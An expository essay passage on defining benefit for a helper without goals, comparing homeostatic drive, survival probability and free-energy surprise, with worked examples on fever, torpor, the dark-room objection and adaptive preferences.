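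Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe in this respect. Give every state a number, its *potential*, and pay the agent the discounted potential of the next state minus the potential of the present one. Payments of this form never change which behaviour is best, and any other kind of bonus may do so. If the potential is −D, the homeostatic reward splits into two parts:

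D now − D next = (D now − γ × D next) − (1 − γ) × D next

The first bracket is a shaping reward of the kind that Ng and colleagues showed does not change the optimal policy. Only the second part, a small penalty for whatever drive remains, affects which policy is optimal. Rewarding reductions in drive without penalizing increases removes the first bracket's guarantee, because the increases no longer cancel the reductions.

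Comparing outcomes with and without help can still credit a helper for treating harm it caused. Suppose the helper injures an animal on Monday and treats it on Tuesday. If the baseline for Tuesday is "no treatment today", the treatment counts as a benefit. To avoid this, the baseline has to be how the animal would have fared without the helper from Monday on.

Discounting creates its own problem. Consider an animal with a steady drive of 10, and a treatment that lowers this to 0 for ten steps and then leaves it at 20 for good. With γ = 0.9, the initial fall adds 10 and the later rise subtracts only 20 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 7, so the treatment scores about 3 and doing nothing scores 0. The helper will choose the treatment, even though the animal ends up twice as far from its set-points. For a helper, it seems better to penalize the drive itself at every step, without a discount, over a stated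 period. The length of that period then has to be chosen, which was also a problem for the survival measure.

### Fever, torpor and the wrong kind of distance

For the mammal, with temperature as the only variable and a weight of 1, a fever of 39 °C scores (39 − 37)² = 4, and torpor at 22 °C scores (22 − 37)² = 225. Both count as bad, although both may serve the animal. A helper trying to lower the drive would cool the feverish animal and warm the torpid one.

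One answer is that the set-points have moved. Modell and colleagues list fever among the normal causes of such a shift. If the set-point during the infection is 39 °C, the fever scores 0 and cooling the animal to 37 °C counts as harm. In torpor the set-point is about 22 °C, so a torpid animal at that temperature also scores 0, while a hypothermic animal at 22 °C still scores 225 because its set-point is still 37 °C.

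The other answer keeps the set-point fixed and adds up the drive over time. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, describe fever as a detour that raises the error in the short run and lowers it in the long run. Suppose a second variable, for the infection, adds 9 to the drive every day if the helper suppresses the fever. If the fever runs, the infection adds 9 on the first day, 1 on the second and nothing on the third, while the temperature adds 4 on each of the first two days. The three-day total is then 18 with the fever and 27 without it. But a helper that looked only one day ahead would compare 13 with the fever to 9 without it, and would suppress the fever.

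A worse fault is that squared distance treats 5 degrees too hot and 5 degrees too cold as equally bad, although this mammal can survive 19 degrees below its set-point and only 5 above. At 42 °C, the upper limit of survival, it scores (42 − 37)² = 25, a ninth of its score in torpor, so the measure rates an animal about to die of heat as much better off than a torpid one. *Interoceptive machine framework* (Candia-Rivera, 2026) allows for this asymmetry by replacing the set-point with a preferred range and penalising deviations differently on either side. A simple version divides each deviation by the distance to the limit on that side before squaring. Both limits then score 1, torpor scores about 0.62 and the fever 0.16. This orders the states sensibly, but the measure now depends on the limits of survival as well as the set-point.

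### Weights and units

To combine several variables into one measure of closeness, we have to decide how much a change in one counts against a change in another, such as temperature against blood sugar. Modell and colleagues give normal ranges of 70 to 110 milligrams per decilitre for blood glucose and 3.5 to 5.0 milliequivalents per litre for potassium. Suppose the set-point is the middle of each range and we score each variable by its squared distance from the set-point. A glucose level of 70 is at the edge of normal and scores 20² = 400, while a potassium level of 5.75 is well outside the normal range but scores only 1.5² = 2.25. If we measure glucose in grams per litre instead, its score drops to 0.04 and the ranking reverses, even though an animal's welfare can't depend on our choice of units.

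Dividing each deviation by half the width of its normal range removes the units. Glucose now scores 1 and potassium 4, so the abnormal reading at least scores higher. But this assumes that equal fractions of a normal range are equally important, which the physiology doesn't guarantee. Suppose a treatment reduces the glucose deviation from 2 half-widths to 1 but raises the potassium deviation from 1 to 1.5. With the squared deviations weighted equally, the treatment has a benefit of 3 − 1.25 = 1.75. If potassium counts three times as much, it does harm, at 3 − 3.75 = −0.75. The choice of variables also affects the weighting. Oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity are all on Modell and colleagues' list, and trouble with breathing can disturb all three, so an equal-weight sum may count one problem three times.

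The survey *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (2017) leaves the modeller free to choose any distance. That is fine for a robot or a simulation, where the modeller can see whether the agent behaves as intended. A definition of benefit needs a reason for its weights, and the two obvious sources both have problems. One is to weight each deviation by how much it raises the risk of death. Yoshida and colleagues mention an argument by Hulme and others that the drive fits curves of survival probability. But then a painful tooth that shortens no life gets no weight, just as it did under the survival measure. The other is to watch which needs the animal attends to first, which amounts to relying on its preferences.

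### Enough is enough

Unlike measures on which more is always better, the drive has a lowest value, whatever the weights. Keramati and Gutkin predict that the value of a meal rises with its size, peaks when the meal exactly fills the deficit, and then falls, eventually below zero. A helper using this measure waters the tree until the roots have what they need, then stops. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) shows how to build such an aim into an agent. The agent's score is minus its distance from zero, so if it starts at −3 and gains 1 for each apple, it will collect three apples and stop.

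Some variables, such as the level of lead in the blood, have no healthy minimum, so the penalty should apply only when they are too high.

This definition puts a ceiling on benefit, because once every variable is at its set-point, nothing more can be good for the animal. If the only variables are temperature, salt and sugar, then company and novelty don't count as benefits in themselves. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that their theory covers only rewards with a regulatory system behind them, and they leave company and novelty as a challenge. Company may fit, since Yoshida and colleagues point to recent work on a circuit in the hypothalamus that appears to regulate social contact much as other circuits regulate hunger. An animal kept alone could then be away from a set-point even if its temperature, salt and sugar were right. Parental sacrifice is harder to fit in. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge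 that an animal may give up its own stability to reproduce, but under this definition a bird that goes hungry to feed its chicks is only harming itself.

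## Defining benefit as low surprise

The drive needs weights, and neither survival curves nor the animal's own priorities provide good ones. A probability model of the animal's usual life provides them automatically. If a variable hardly ever moves, even a small departure is improbable. The third goal-free definition therefore scores a system by its surprise under such a model:

benefit = surprise without help − surprise with help

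Most work on this measure comes from research on the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed in the mid-2000s as a theory of the brain and later extended to anything that persists.

### From persistence to surprise

Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of a mammal's molecules make a living mammal, yet the mammal stays within that fraction for years. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) describes such systems with an equation that splits each change into a regular tendency, which depends on the present state, and random fluctuations. The equation applies to systems with an *attracting set*, a collection of characteristic states that the system comes to occupy whatever state it starts in. The probability of finding the system in any given state stays the same for as long as the system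 lasts.

In a simple case, random disturbances push the mammal's temperature up and down, and regulation pulls it back towards 37 °C, more strongly the further it has strayed. A long record of its temperature would form a bell curve around 37 °C. Regulation always pulls towards the peak of this curve, where probability is highest and surprise is lowest. In the general version given by Friston and colleagues, the non-random part of the motion, apart from a correction term, descends towards lower surprise and circulates among states of equal surprise.

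Surprise averaged over a long time equals *entropy*, a measure of how widely a system spreads over its possible states. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* uses this to connect survival with surprise, because a system that keeps its states within bounds has to keep its long-run average surprise low. This step assumes that following one system for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many copies of it at once. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a fish. Successful fish are nearly always in water, so being out of water is a high-surprise state, whatever the fish feels.

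### Free energy as a ceiling on surprise

An animal can't look up how probable its sensations are. To calculate this, it would have to add up the contributions of every combination of hidden causes, and 30 causes that are each either present or absent already make more than a billion combinations. Free energy gets around the sum. It needs only a *generative model*, which gives the joint probability p(causes, observations), and a current guess about the causes, q(causes). Its definition can be written as

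F = KL[q(causes), p(causes given observations)] − ln p(observations)

The last term is surprise. In the first term, p(causes given observations) is the conclusion that Bayes' rule would draw from the model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess is from that conclusion. It is the average, under the guess, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. Since it is zero for a perfect guess and positive for any other, F is never lower than surprise. The animal can't compute either term separately, but their sum simplifies to something it can compute:

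F = average under q of [ln q(causes) − ln p(causes, observations)]

Suppose a mammal's skin feels cold. In the animal's model, a cold wind blows 20% of the time, and its skin feels cold 90% of the time in the wind and 5% of the time otherwise. Cold skin then has a probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22 and a surprise of 1.51 *nats*, the unit for natural logarithms. If the animal guesses that the chance of wind is 50%, F is 1.77. By Bayes' rule, the chance is 82%, and changing the guess to 82% lowers F to 1.51. No other guess can lower F further, but the animal can lower it by warming its skin in a burrow. Warm skin has a probability of 0.78, so its surprise is only 0.25.

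In *active inference*, perception lowers free energy by revising the guess, and action lowers it by changing the observations. An animal whose model firmly predicts a temperature of 37 °C will act to make the prediction come true. Buckley and colleagues remark that such expectations in effect encode the organism's desires, and that the theory assumes they favour survival, perhaps because evolution shaped them. This assumption matters because expectations can also be harmful. *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle* (Joffily and Coricelli, 2013) mentions a rabbit that expects to visit foxes, which would keep its surprise low only for a short time.

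A helper can also lower an animal's free energy by correcting a mistaken guess, even if nothing else improves. A patient who learns the right diagnosis may benefit in this way. But it is hard to say what a tree's guess would be, so for trees it is better to use surprise itself, calculated from the helper's model of the tree.

### Risk and ambiguity

Plans need a different score because their observations haven't happened yet. Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues (2024), in *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents*, divide this score, the *expected free energy*, into two parts:

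expected free energy = risk + ambiguity

Risk is the divergence between a plan's predicted outcomes and the *preferred distribution*, the probabilities that the agent's model assigns to outcomes it treats as normal or desirable. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent would still be, on average, about what it will observe if it knew the true state of the world.

Suppose a mammal can feed in a thicket or in a meadow, and its preferred distribution gives a 95% probability to no predator being nearby. In the thicket, a predator is near 5% of the time. This matches the preferred distribution exactly, so the risk is zero. But the animal sees so little there that alarming and reassuring signs are equally likely whether or not a predator is near, which makes the ambiguity ln 2, or 0.69. In the meadow, a predator is near 10% of the time, for a risk of 0.02, but the animal can always see it, so the ambiguity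 is zero. The meadow is the better choice because its risk and ambiguity add up to only 0.02, compared with 0.69 for the thicket.

That may be a sensible choice for the animal, since it can run from a predator it sees. Smith, Varshney and colleagues (2022) explain in *A computational neuroscience perspective on subjective wellbeing within the active inference framework* that minimizing expected free energy makes agents explore first and pursue rewards once they know how to get them. But if the animal cannot escape, it would be odd to say that a helper benefits it by moving it to a place with twice as many predators, just because it can see them coming.

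Risk alone also gives odd results, because it penalizes any mismatch with the preferred distribution, including a favourable one. A place with no predators has a risk of ln(1/0.95), about 0.05, which is higher than the meadow's. Average surprise ranks the three places correctly, at 0.05 for the predator-free place, 0.20 for the thicket and 0.35 for the meadow. Da Costa and colleagues point out that risk makes agents cautious, because it steers them away from outcomes that are very unlikely under the preferred distribution. Average surprise also penalizes those outcomes heavily, but it doesn't penalize safety, so it is the better basis for defining benefit.

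### Well-being as log evidence

Da Costa and colleagues define well-being directly:

well-being(t) = ln P(d) = −harm(t)

P is the agent's generative model and d is the data it has at time t. In statistics, the *evidence* for a model is the probability it gives to the data, so well-being here is log evidence, or minus surprise. In practice, minus free energy is used as a proxy for it. The formula defines harm as a level rather than a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, so even a healthy agent suffers a little harm whenever its model gave the data a probability below 1.

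The formula doesn't specify how much of the past d includes. If d is the agent's whole history, every new observation with a probability below 1 lowers the score. At 0.3 nats of surprise a day, an animal that lives for 1,000 days scores −300, while one that dies after 100 days scores −30. Averaging per day gives both animals the same score, −0.3. To make early death count as bad, one has to score both animals over the same 1,000 days and treat the state of a dead body as extremely improbable for a living animal.

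What the data measure also matters. Da Costa and colleagues note that modellers usually draw the boundary of an agent around its brain, so the body counts as part of the outside world. An injury then lowers well-being only through its effects on the brain. Carbon monoxide, which has no smell, can poison someone before they notice anything wrong, and their log evidence may stay high until they do. A tree has no brain to supply the data, so a helper would have to score measurements of its sap, roots and leaves.

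Da Costa and colleagues call their definition "fairly established" in the active inference literature. They also cite a finding that the resulting equations reproduce known behaviour of biological populations under stress. But a quantity can predict how a population behaves without measuring what is good for its members. For the definition, they cite Smith and colleagues, who suggest that keeping free energy low could correspond to high subjective well-being but acknowledge that nobody had tested this directly.

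### Feeling good as falling error

Another view within the field is that feeling good depends on how fast free energy is falling, whatever its level. Joffily and Coricelli define *valence*, how positive or negative a state is, as

valence = −(rate of change of F)

They then distinguish emotions by whether the change in F is speeding up or slowing down. An agent is hopeful when F is falling at an increasing rate and happy when the fall is slowing. It is fearful when F is rising at an increasing rate and unhappy when the rise is slowing. It feels relief when a rise turns into a fall, and disappointment when a fall turns into a rise. Negative valence also makes the agent learn faster, because rising free energy suggests that the world has changed. If F is constant, valence is neutral even when F is high, so an animal that has been cold for a month has the same valence as a healthy one.

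In *Deeply Felt Affect* (2021), Hesp, Smith and colleagues tie valence to an agent's confidence in its own plans. Their simulated agent learned its way around a T-shaped maze before they reversed the conditions. It inferred whether it was in a good or bad state from changes in how well its plans were working. In *The Predictive Dynamics of Happiness and Well-Being* (2021), Miller, Rietveld and Kiverstein use the change in prediction errors over time to explain both momentary happiness and long-term well-being. Da Costa and colleagues cite the latter paper in support of the log-evidence definition, which suggests that "fairly established" overstates the agreement.

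There is some evidence that changes matter for momentary happiness. *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being* found that people's happiness during a game of chance depended on their recent expectations and on how far the results differed from them, rather than on their current earnings. The result held up in a replication with 18,420 people. Smith and colleagues also describe findings that a reward makes people happier when they did not expect it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that well-being is low surprise. On the other hand, people report being happier when the odds are stable. These experiments measured errors in predicting *reward*, which can be positive or negative, whereas surprise depends only on how improbable an event is and can be the same for a windfall and a robbery.

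The two views are related, because valence added up over a period equals F at the start minus F at the end, just as undiscounted homeostatic reward added up to the first drive minus the last. A helper who compares total valence with and without help will therefore get the same answer as one who compares the final levels of free energy. Neither comparison counts what happens in between. Two animals that start and finish warm have the same total valence, even if one spends an hour in the cold and the other ten days. Adding up the level of free energy over time does distinguish them, and it also works for trees, which may have no feelings. The level therefore seems the better choice for a goal-free definition.

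### The earlier measures as special cases

A helper who measures surprise has to choose a preferred distribution, and two simple choices lead back to the earlier definitions. The first is a bell curve. If h is a regulated variable, h* its set-point and σ the standard deviation of the curve, then

surprise = (h − h*)²/(2σ²) + ln(σ√(2π))

The last term is the same for every value of h, so it cancels when we compare outcomes with and without help. This leaves the drive, multiplied by 1/(2σ²). For a simple brain model, Buckley and colleagues derive a similar expression for free energy, a sum of squared prediction errors, each divided by its variance.

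This solves the problem of units, because σ is in the same units as h. It also avoids counting one breathing problem three times, through oxygen, carbon dioxide and acidity. Suppose all three are one standard deviation off in the directions they usually move together. This would add 1.5 nats if they were independent, but only 0.54 if each pair had a correlation of 0.9. A single variable would add 0.5.

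One weakness of the weights is that how much a variable moves depends on how much the environment disturbs it, as well as on how well the body regulates it. If the mammal moves to a sheltered pen and its temperature varies half as much, a helper who refits the curve will count the same 2-degree fever four times as heavily, even though the fever is no more dangerous. A variable may also be steady without mattering much, like the number of toes an animal has.

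The second choice is a flat distribution over the viable set. For the mammal's limits of 18 to 42 °C, every temperature within the limits has the same surprise, ln 24 or about 3.2, and every temperature outside them has infinite surprise. This reproduces Ashby's limits, but if there is any chance of death both with and without help, the average surprise is infinite in both cases and we can't subtract one average from the other.

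One can avoid this by scoring only whether the system leaves the viable set within time T, and giving that outcome a small preferred probability, such as 1 in 1,000. Each percentage point off the chance of leaving then lowers average surprise by about 0.07 nats, so

benefit = 6.9 × the fall in the probability of leaving K

This is the survival formula multiplied by a constant. The gift of food that reduced an animal's chance of dying from 1 to 0.3 is worth 4.8 nats. A different small probability would change the constant but not the ranking. The viability kernel still needs a separate calculation, because it depends on where the system can go next, which a preferred distribution over states doesn't specify.

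### Fever and torpor again

Other distributions can have several peaks or be asymmetric, and the choice greatly changes the results for the mammal. The first column below uses a bell curve with a mean of 37 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C. The second is for an animal that also spends a tenth of its time in torpor, when its temperature has a mean of 22 °C and a standard deviation of 2 °C.

| State | Surprise without torpor in the model | Surprise with torpor in the model |
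|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 37 °C | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Fever, 39 °C | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Torpor, 22 °C | 450 | 3.9 |

Including torpor makes it fairly ordinary, without anyone having to say that the animal's set-point has moved. The fever hardly changes, because the second peak is too far away to affect it. (For a continuous variable these figures use probability density, so switching to Fahrenheit would add 0.6 to all of them, but the differences would stay the same.)

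An animal freezing to death with a body temperature of 22 °C also scores 3.9, so the model needs a second variable for whether temperature regulation is still working. If regulation has failed in only one in a million cases where such animals are at 22 °C, the freezing animal's score rises to 17.7, while the torpid animal's stays at 3.9.

Adding a second variable also helps with fever. Leaving torpor aside, suppose the animal has an infection 1% of the time, and its temperature when infected follows a bell curve around 39 °C with the same standard deviation of 0.5. Being infected with a temperature of 39 °C has a surprise of 4.8, with 4.6 from the infection and 0.2 from the temperature. Cooling the animal to 37 °C without curing it raises the total to 12.8, because infected animals are rarely that cool. Curing the infection and letting the temperature return to normal reduces it to 0.2. A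 helper using this model would therefore treat the infection and leave the fever alone. The drive could give the same result only with a shifted set-point or a longer time horizon.

### From what is usual to what is good

Friston and colleagues describe their principle as so simple that it is "(almost) tautological". If we define a lasting thing as one that keeps returning to certain states, we will usually find it in states that are probable for it. They compare this to the principle of least action in physics, which physicists can use to calculate a ball's path once they know the details, but not to learn how to throw it. A specific generative model of a mammal can turn out to be wrong, but the principle is a mathematical statement and can't be falsified. Da Costa and colleagues likewise call it a tautology that a system's most likely behaviour maximizes the evidence for a model of its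 world.

The surprise scores are still meaningful, but these points limit how much the principle supports them as a measure of benefit. Friston and colleagues say that many biological theories address what things must do in order to exist, while theirs addresses the question "if things exist, what must they do?" A helper needs an answer to the first question, often about something that may soon stop existing. The theory's unchanging probabilities hold only while the system lasts. A helper can reasonably take them from an animal's healthy years and use them to judge its condition when it is dying, but that is the helper's decision and doesn't follow from the mathematics.

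Taking the probabilities from what actually happens to an animal can also make its misfortunes look normal. Suppose a mammal has always lived in a wet burrow, and its temperature stays around 35 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Under a model fitted to its own record, 35 °C has a surprise of 0.2 and 37 °C has a surprise of 8.2, so warming the animal to 37 °C by drying out the burrow would count as harming it. The fitted model gives this animal's life the lowest average surprise of any model, however miserable that life is. *How Stress Can Change Our Deepest Preferences* similarly explains how people get used to stress as a change in their deepest preferences. Under a model fitted to other members of the species, drying the burrow would count as a benefit, but someone has to decide which members to include.

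When researchers call the principle normative, they often mean something weaker than a claim about what is good. *Normativity of Predictions* explains that the theory is called normative because it provides a well-defined quantity for action and perception to optimize. The same paper reports an objection from the philosopher Mark Bickhard, who thinks that minimizing uncertainty is not enough for normativity because it is only a supposed effect of past natural selection. According to *The Dialectics of Free Energy Minimization*, the only norm in the framework is the tendency of living things to resist disorder, and everything else depends on how the particular organism is built. Bickhard's objection seems right about benefit, since physicists can describe a thrown ball's path as optimal even though the ball is no better off for following it.

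Another doubt is whether the model is "the agent's own." Van Es argues in *Living models or life modelled?* that these models are tools scientists use to understand organisms, and that an organism does not contain a model just because its workings match the mathematics. If so, the P in Da Costa and colleagues' formula comes from an observer, and two observers using different models may disagree about how well an animal is doing. In the mammal example, torpor had a surprise of 450 under one model and 3.9 under the other.

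Defining benefit as low surprise requires the extra premise that it is good for an organism to stay within the range of states in which its kind lives well. Most people would accept this premise for a tree or a mammal, and surprise then gives a precise way to apply it. But deciding what counts as living well requires something other than how often states occur. Vets rely on a similar judgment when they compare an animal's blood test with a reference range from healthy animals, since someone had to decide which animals were healthy before calculating the range.

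## Testing the definition against the dark room

A dark, silent, empty room is about as predictable as a place can be. If low surprise is good for an animal, then shutting it in such a room and leaving it there seems to benefit it greatly. Critics usually raise this *dark-room objection* against the free energy principle as a theory of behaviour, because real animals play and explore instead of staying in the dark. The objection also threatens the definition of benefit, which a successful defence of the theory may not protect.

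### Surprise depends on the creature

Thornton, Friston and Clark present the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (2012), written as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Thornton, the information theorist, points out that surprise depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. Someone who arrives at a football match and finds the players running around the edge of the pitch can decide that it is an athletics meeting, and then the running is no longer surprising. If agents can interpret the world however they like, they can avoid surprise anywhere, and the claim that animals reduce surprise becomes true by definition. If they have no interpretation, and the probabilities are just the frequencies of their raw sensations, the claim is definite but absurd, because it implies that their best strategy is to go to the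 least stimulating place nearby and never move again.

Friston, the physicist, distinguishes two quantities in reply. The entropy of an animal's sensations, H(s), measures only how varied they are, and a dark room makes it low. Average surprise, H(s | m), also depends on the model m that the animal embodies. A dark room makes this low only if evolution or development has fitted the animal to live in one, as it has for animals that live in caves. An animal that expects a rich environment will find the room surprising and leave at the first opportunity. Friston admits this amounts to saying that dark-room agents "can only exist if they can exist", and compares the tautology to the one in natural selection.

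Clark, the philosopher, accepts the reply but worries that it is too accommodating. Almost any way of life is compatible with low surprise, given suitable expectations, so most of the explanation lies in the expectations. Thornton similarly objects at the end that the principle depends on these other influences working properly but cannot account for them.

Surprise depends on the creature, which is an advantage for a definition of benefit. Moving a cave fish to a sunlit pond shouldn't count as helping it just because most fish like ponds. But the definition also has the weakness that Clark and Thornton identify, since whether it counts the dark room as beneficial will depend on which expectations the helper uses.

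### Why animals leave

Sims (2017), in *The Problems with Prediction*, argues that the objection combines three worries. The "negative problem" is that minimizing surprise seems to require minimizing stimulation, and Friston's distinction deals with that. The "positive problem" is that a creature guided only by what is probable would have no reason to play, explore or take advantage of a windfall. Sims quotes an example from Gershman and Daw, who ask whether a wolf that meets a sudden abundance of deer should eat only its usual amount. The "triviality problem", which comes from Thornton, is that one can explain any behaviour by adding a suitable expectation. Solving the positive problem by adding such expectations makes the triviality problem worse.

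If prediction error is all that matters, an animal that correctly expects to starve in a dark room has no reason to leave. Many people first think that hunger would drive it out. In *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), Sun and Firestone reply by quoting the philosopher Colin Klein, who points out that hunger in a dark room is easy to predict: "I will get more and more hungry, and then die".

To explain why the animal gets up, the theory must assume that it predicts it will be fed and keeps predicting this while it goes hungry. But a thirsty animal can remove the mismatch between prediction and sensation either by drinking or by ceasing to predict that it will drink, and the second may well be easier. One proposal is that some predictions, such as "I drink when I'm thirsty", cannot be revised. Sun and Firestone, again drawing on Klein, object that people do revise that prediction when they learn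 that the water is unsafe, or when they are fasting or on hunger strike. If every exception were added, the prediction would describe what people do without explaining why they do it.

Klein (2018) concludes in *What do predictive coders want?* that the solutions predictive theories of the brain offer to the dark room problem either fail to fit the evidence or require too much computation. The free energy principle might avoid the problem, but only as an idealization that is literally false of real animals. In an unpublished note, *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) adds that survival often depends on speed. A system that corrects itself through error signals has to test and revise its guesses, which takes too long when a lion is approaching.

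In *Controlled Optimism* (2020), Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark defend predictions that persist despite contrary evidence. They argue that animals have to be optimists, because an expectation can only make itself true if the animal holds it before there is evidence for it. A body keeps expecting adequate glucose during a famine, and this expectation drives the animal to forage. Whether an expectation yields to evidence depends on its *precision*, the confidence the model assigns to it. Some bodily expectations have high precision from birth. Others gain or lose it through habit and social learning, so a hunger striker can temporarily give a political commitment more precision than the signals from an empty stomach. By contrast, a child who sees herself as brilliant at maths gives up that expectation when she finds out she isn't.

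This fits a diagnosis made the year before in *The dark room problem in predictive processing and active inference* (Baltieri and Buckley, 2019). The paper used a simulated agent to study the paradox and attributed it mainly to the old assumption that agents should have accurate models of the world. An agent whose model is usefully wrong, such as one that expects food where there is none, has a reason to move.

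Sun and Firestone object in their rejoinder, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain* (2020), that one cannot say which predictions are optimistic without knowing what the agent wants. A feast with friends is an optimistic prediction for most people, but an ascetic might hope for a day of solitary meditation. They also point out that people often try to make their own predictions false. Someone who expects to drink too much on a night out may bring less cash. If predictions drove action by fulfilling themselves, the expectation should make that person drink more.

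*Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum, 2024) offers the most convincing resolution, showing that the two sides were often discussing different theories. In the optimistic version, an agent has only predictions, some harder to revise than others. In the newer version, which uses expected free energy, the agent stores its beliefs about the world separately from its preferred distribution. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but lives in a world where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue, yet still prefers red. Likewise, an animal in a dark room can be certain that it will go hungry if it stays, and leave because it prefers being fed. They conclude that preferred outcomes do everything that desires do. If so, the theory can explain why animals leave, but its proponents can no longer claim to explain action by prediction alone.

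Recent work on artificial agents supports this reading. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) observes that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do, so designers have to specify the preferred distribution in advance. It adds that the literature has hardly examined how to do this. The dark room problem can still arise in practice. *Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (2024) tests a preferred distribution that favours whatever the agent's model predicts with confidence. Under the conventional formula, the agent would then stay where everything is predictable, so the designers adjust a scaling parameter to make it choose actions that should improve its model.

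### Whether the room would be good for them

Whether animals would enter a dark room is a separate question from whether the room would be good for them, which is what a helper needs to know. Animals sometimes resist or ignore what would help them. An injured animal will struggle to get out of a vet's cage that could save its life, and the thirsty animals in Keramati and Gutkin's account never came to use the key that sent water straight to their stomachs. So the fact that animals avoid dark rooms doesn't show that the rooms are bad for them.

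Applied to this second question, Friston's reply is that the room is bad for an animal because being there is improbable under the animal's preferred distribution. An example shows how much this claim depends on the distribution. Suppose an animal ends the day either fed or hungry. It will certainly be hungry if it stays in the room, but if it forages, it will be fed with probability 0.7. It can always tell whether it is fed or hungry, so we can ignore ambiguity.

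Scored by predictability alone, the room wins. Its outcome is certain, so its entropy is 0, while the entropy of foraging is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61 nats

Now suppose the preferred distribution gives a probability of 0.95 to being fed and 0.05 to being hungry. The risk of each plan, its divergence from this distribution, is

room: ln(1/0.05) = 3.00

foraging: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05) = 0.32

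Foraging is now much better, as it should be. But consider a captive that has gone hungry for so long that its distribution has adapted, and gives 0.95 to being hungry. Then

room: ln(1/0.95) = 0.05

foraging: 0.7 ln(0.7/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.95) = 1.50

and the room wins again. Average surprise, which is a better basis for a definition of benefit than risk, ranks the options in the same way.

| Score, in nats (lower is better) | Room | Foraging |
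|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the outcome | 0 | 0.61 |
| Risk, if being fed is normal | 3.00 | 0.32 |
| Risk, if being hungry is normal | 0.05 | 1.50 |
| Average surprise, if being fed is normal | 3.00 | 0.93 |
| Average surprise, if being hungry is normal | 0.05 | 2.11 |

Opening the door has a benefit of 2.06 nats for the first animal and −2.06 nats for the captive when benefit is measured by average surprise. The room, the food and the chance of finding it are the same for both, and a meal would nourish the captive just as well, so the difference comes entirely from their preferred distributions. The benefit is positive when the preferred distribution makes being fed more likely than being hungry, and negative when it makes being fed less likely.

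The choice of outcomes matters as much as their probabilities. Sun and Firestone imagine a "Homeostatic Room", where a drip supplies the right nutrients and a thermostat keeps the temperature comfortable. The occupant is always fed, so if being fed is normal, the occupant's average surprise is only 0.05, compared with 0.93 for foraging. The room also scores highly on the other two measures, like the incubator and the pen.

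Sun and Firestone accept that a surprise-minimizer might leave even this room if it also expected to see its friends and go hiking. Similarly, a helper could add company, movement and variety to the list of outcomes so that the room scores badly. But, as with the pen, someone would have to decide what belongs on the list, and the ascetic's list would differ from most people's. Low surprise passes the dark-room test only if the helper starts with a distribution in which life in the room is already abnormal.

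### The contented captive

The captive resembles the mammal in the wet burrow, for which being cold had become normal. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid and colleagues, 2021) describes an artificial agent whose preferences also adapt to whatever it experiences. According to Junker and colleagues, the agent first explores and learns how its environment works, then comes to prefer the outcomes it observes most often. They compare it to a visitor in an Italian village who orders at random, gets spaghetti slightly more often than anything else, and ends up eating it every night for life. In simulations where the agent met obstacles more often than its goal, it learned to seek out the obstacles.

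Suppose a captive with this learning rule starts with preferences that carry the weight of 20 days' experience, 19 fed and 1 hungry, and each hungry day in the room adds one more. After 18 days, the two outcomes are equally probable. From the 19th day, measured by average surprise, opening the door counts as a harm, so whoever locked the animal in could turn its imprisonment into a benefit just by waiting. After 360 days, the probability of a hungry day reaches the 0.95 used in the example.

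Philosophers and economists call this the problem of *adaptive preferences*. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. If we measure the fox's welfare by whether its preferences are satisfied, it has lost nothing. Amartya Sen applied the point to poverty. People deprived for a long time often stop hoping for what they can't have and learn to be content with little, so a measure of welfare based on desire or satisfaction understates their deprivation. Martha Nussbaum responded by drawing up a list of central capabilities, such as being able to have good health, to play and to live with others, and judging people's lives by what is open to them, even if they have stopped wanting it.

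This problem also affects a goal-free definition, because the captive's distribution adapts much as a desire would. The reason is cruder than the fox's, since repetition alone is enough. The older measures do better here because the captive's energy reserves are still far from their set-point and close to the limit of survival, whatever it has come to expect. Both the drive and the survival formula therefore count a meal as a benefit. They lose this advantage if the helper lets the set-points drift towards the animal's recent average.

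Not every adaptation is a loss. Elster distinguished the fox's unconscious adjustment from the deliberate reshaping of one's own desires, which can be a sensible way to live within limits. A runner who loses a leg and takes up the piano may have a good life, and it would be wrong to keep judging that life by the running it no longer includes. The cave fish is an even clearer case, since its ancestors adapted to darkness so thoroughly that it now lives well there. The cave fish and the captive both find the dark normal, so their preferred distributions don't distinguish them, and we have to look at how each fares in the dark.

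One might reply that a real captive never adapts completely. Sims considers another of Gershman and Daw's examples, a woman who has been poor all her life and holds a winning lottery ticket. Wealth would be a very improbable state for her, which would seem to imply that she should refuse the prize. Sims answers that the woman also has deeper expectations, such as being able to feed herself, and that these outweigh her experience of poverty. This is plausible for food, and it agrees with what Van de Cruys and colleagues say about glucose in a famine. If such an expectation survives in the captive, and the helper gives it enough weight, opening the door counts as a benefit again.

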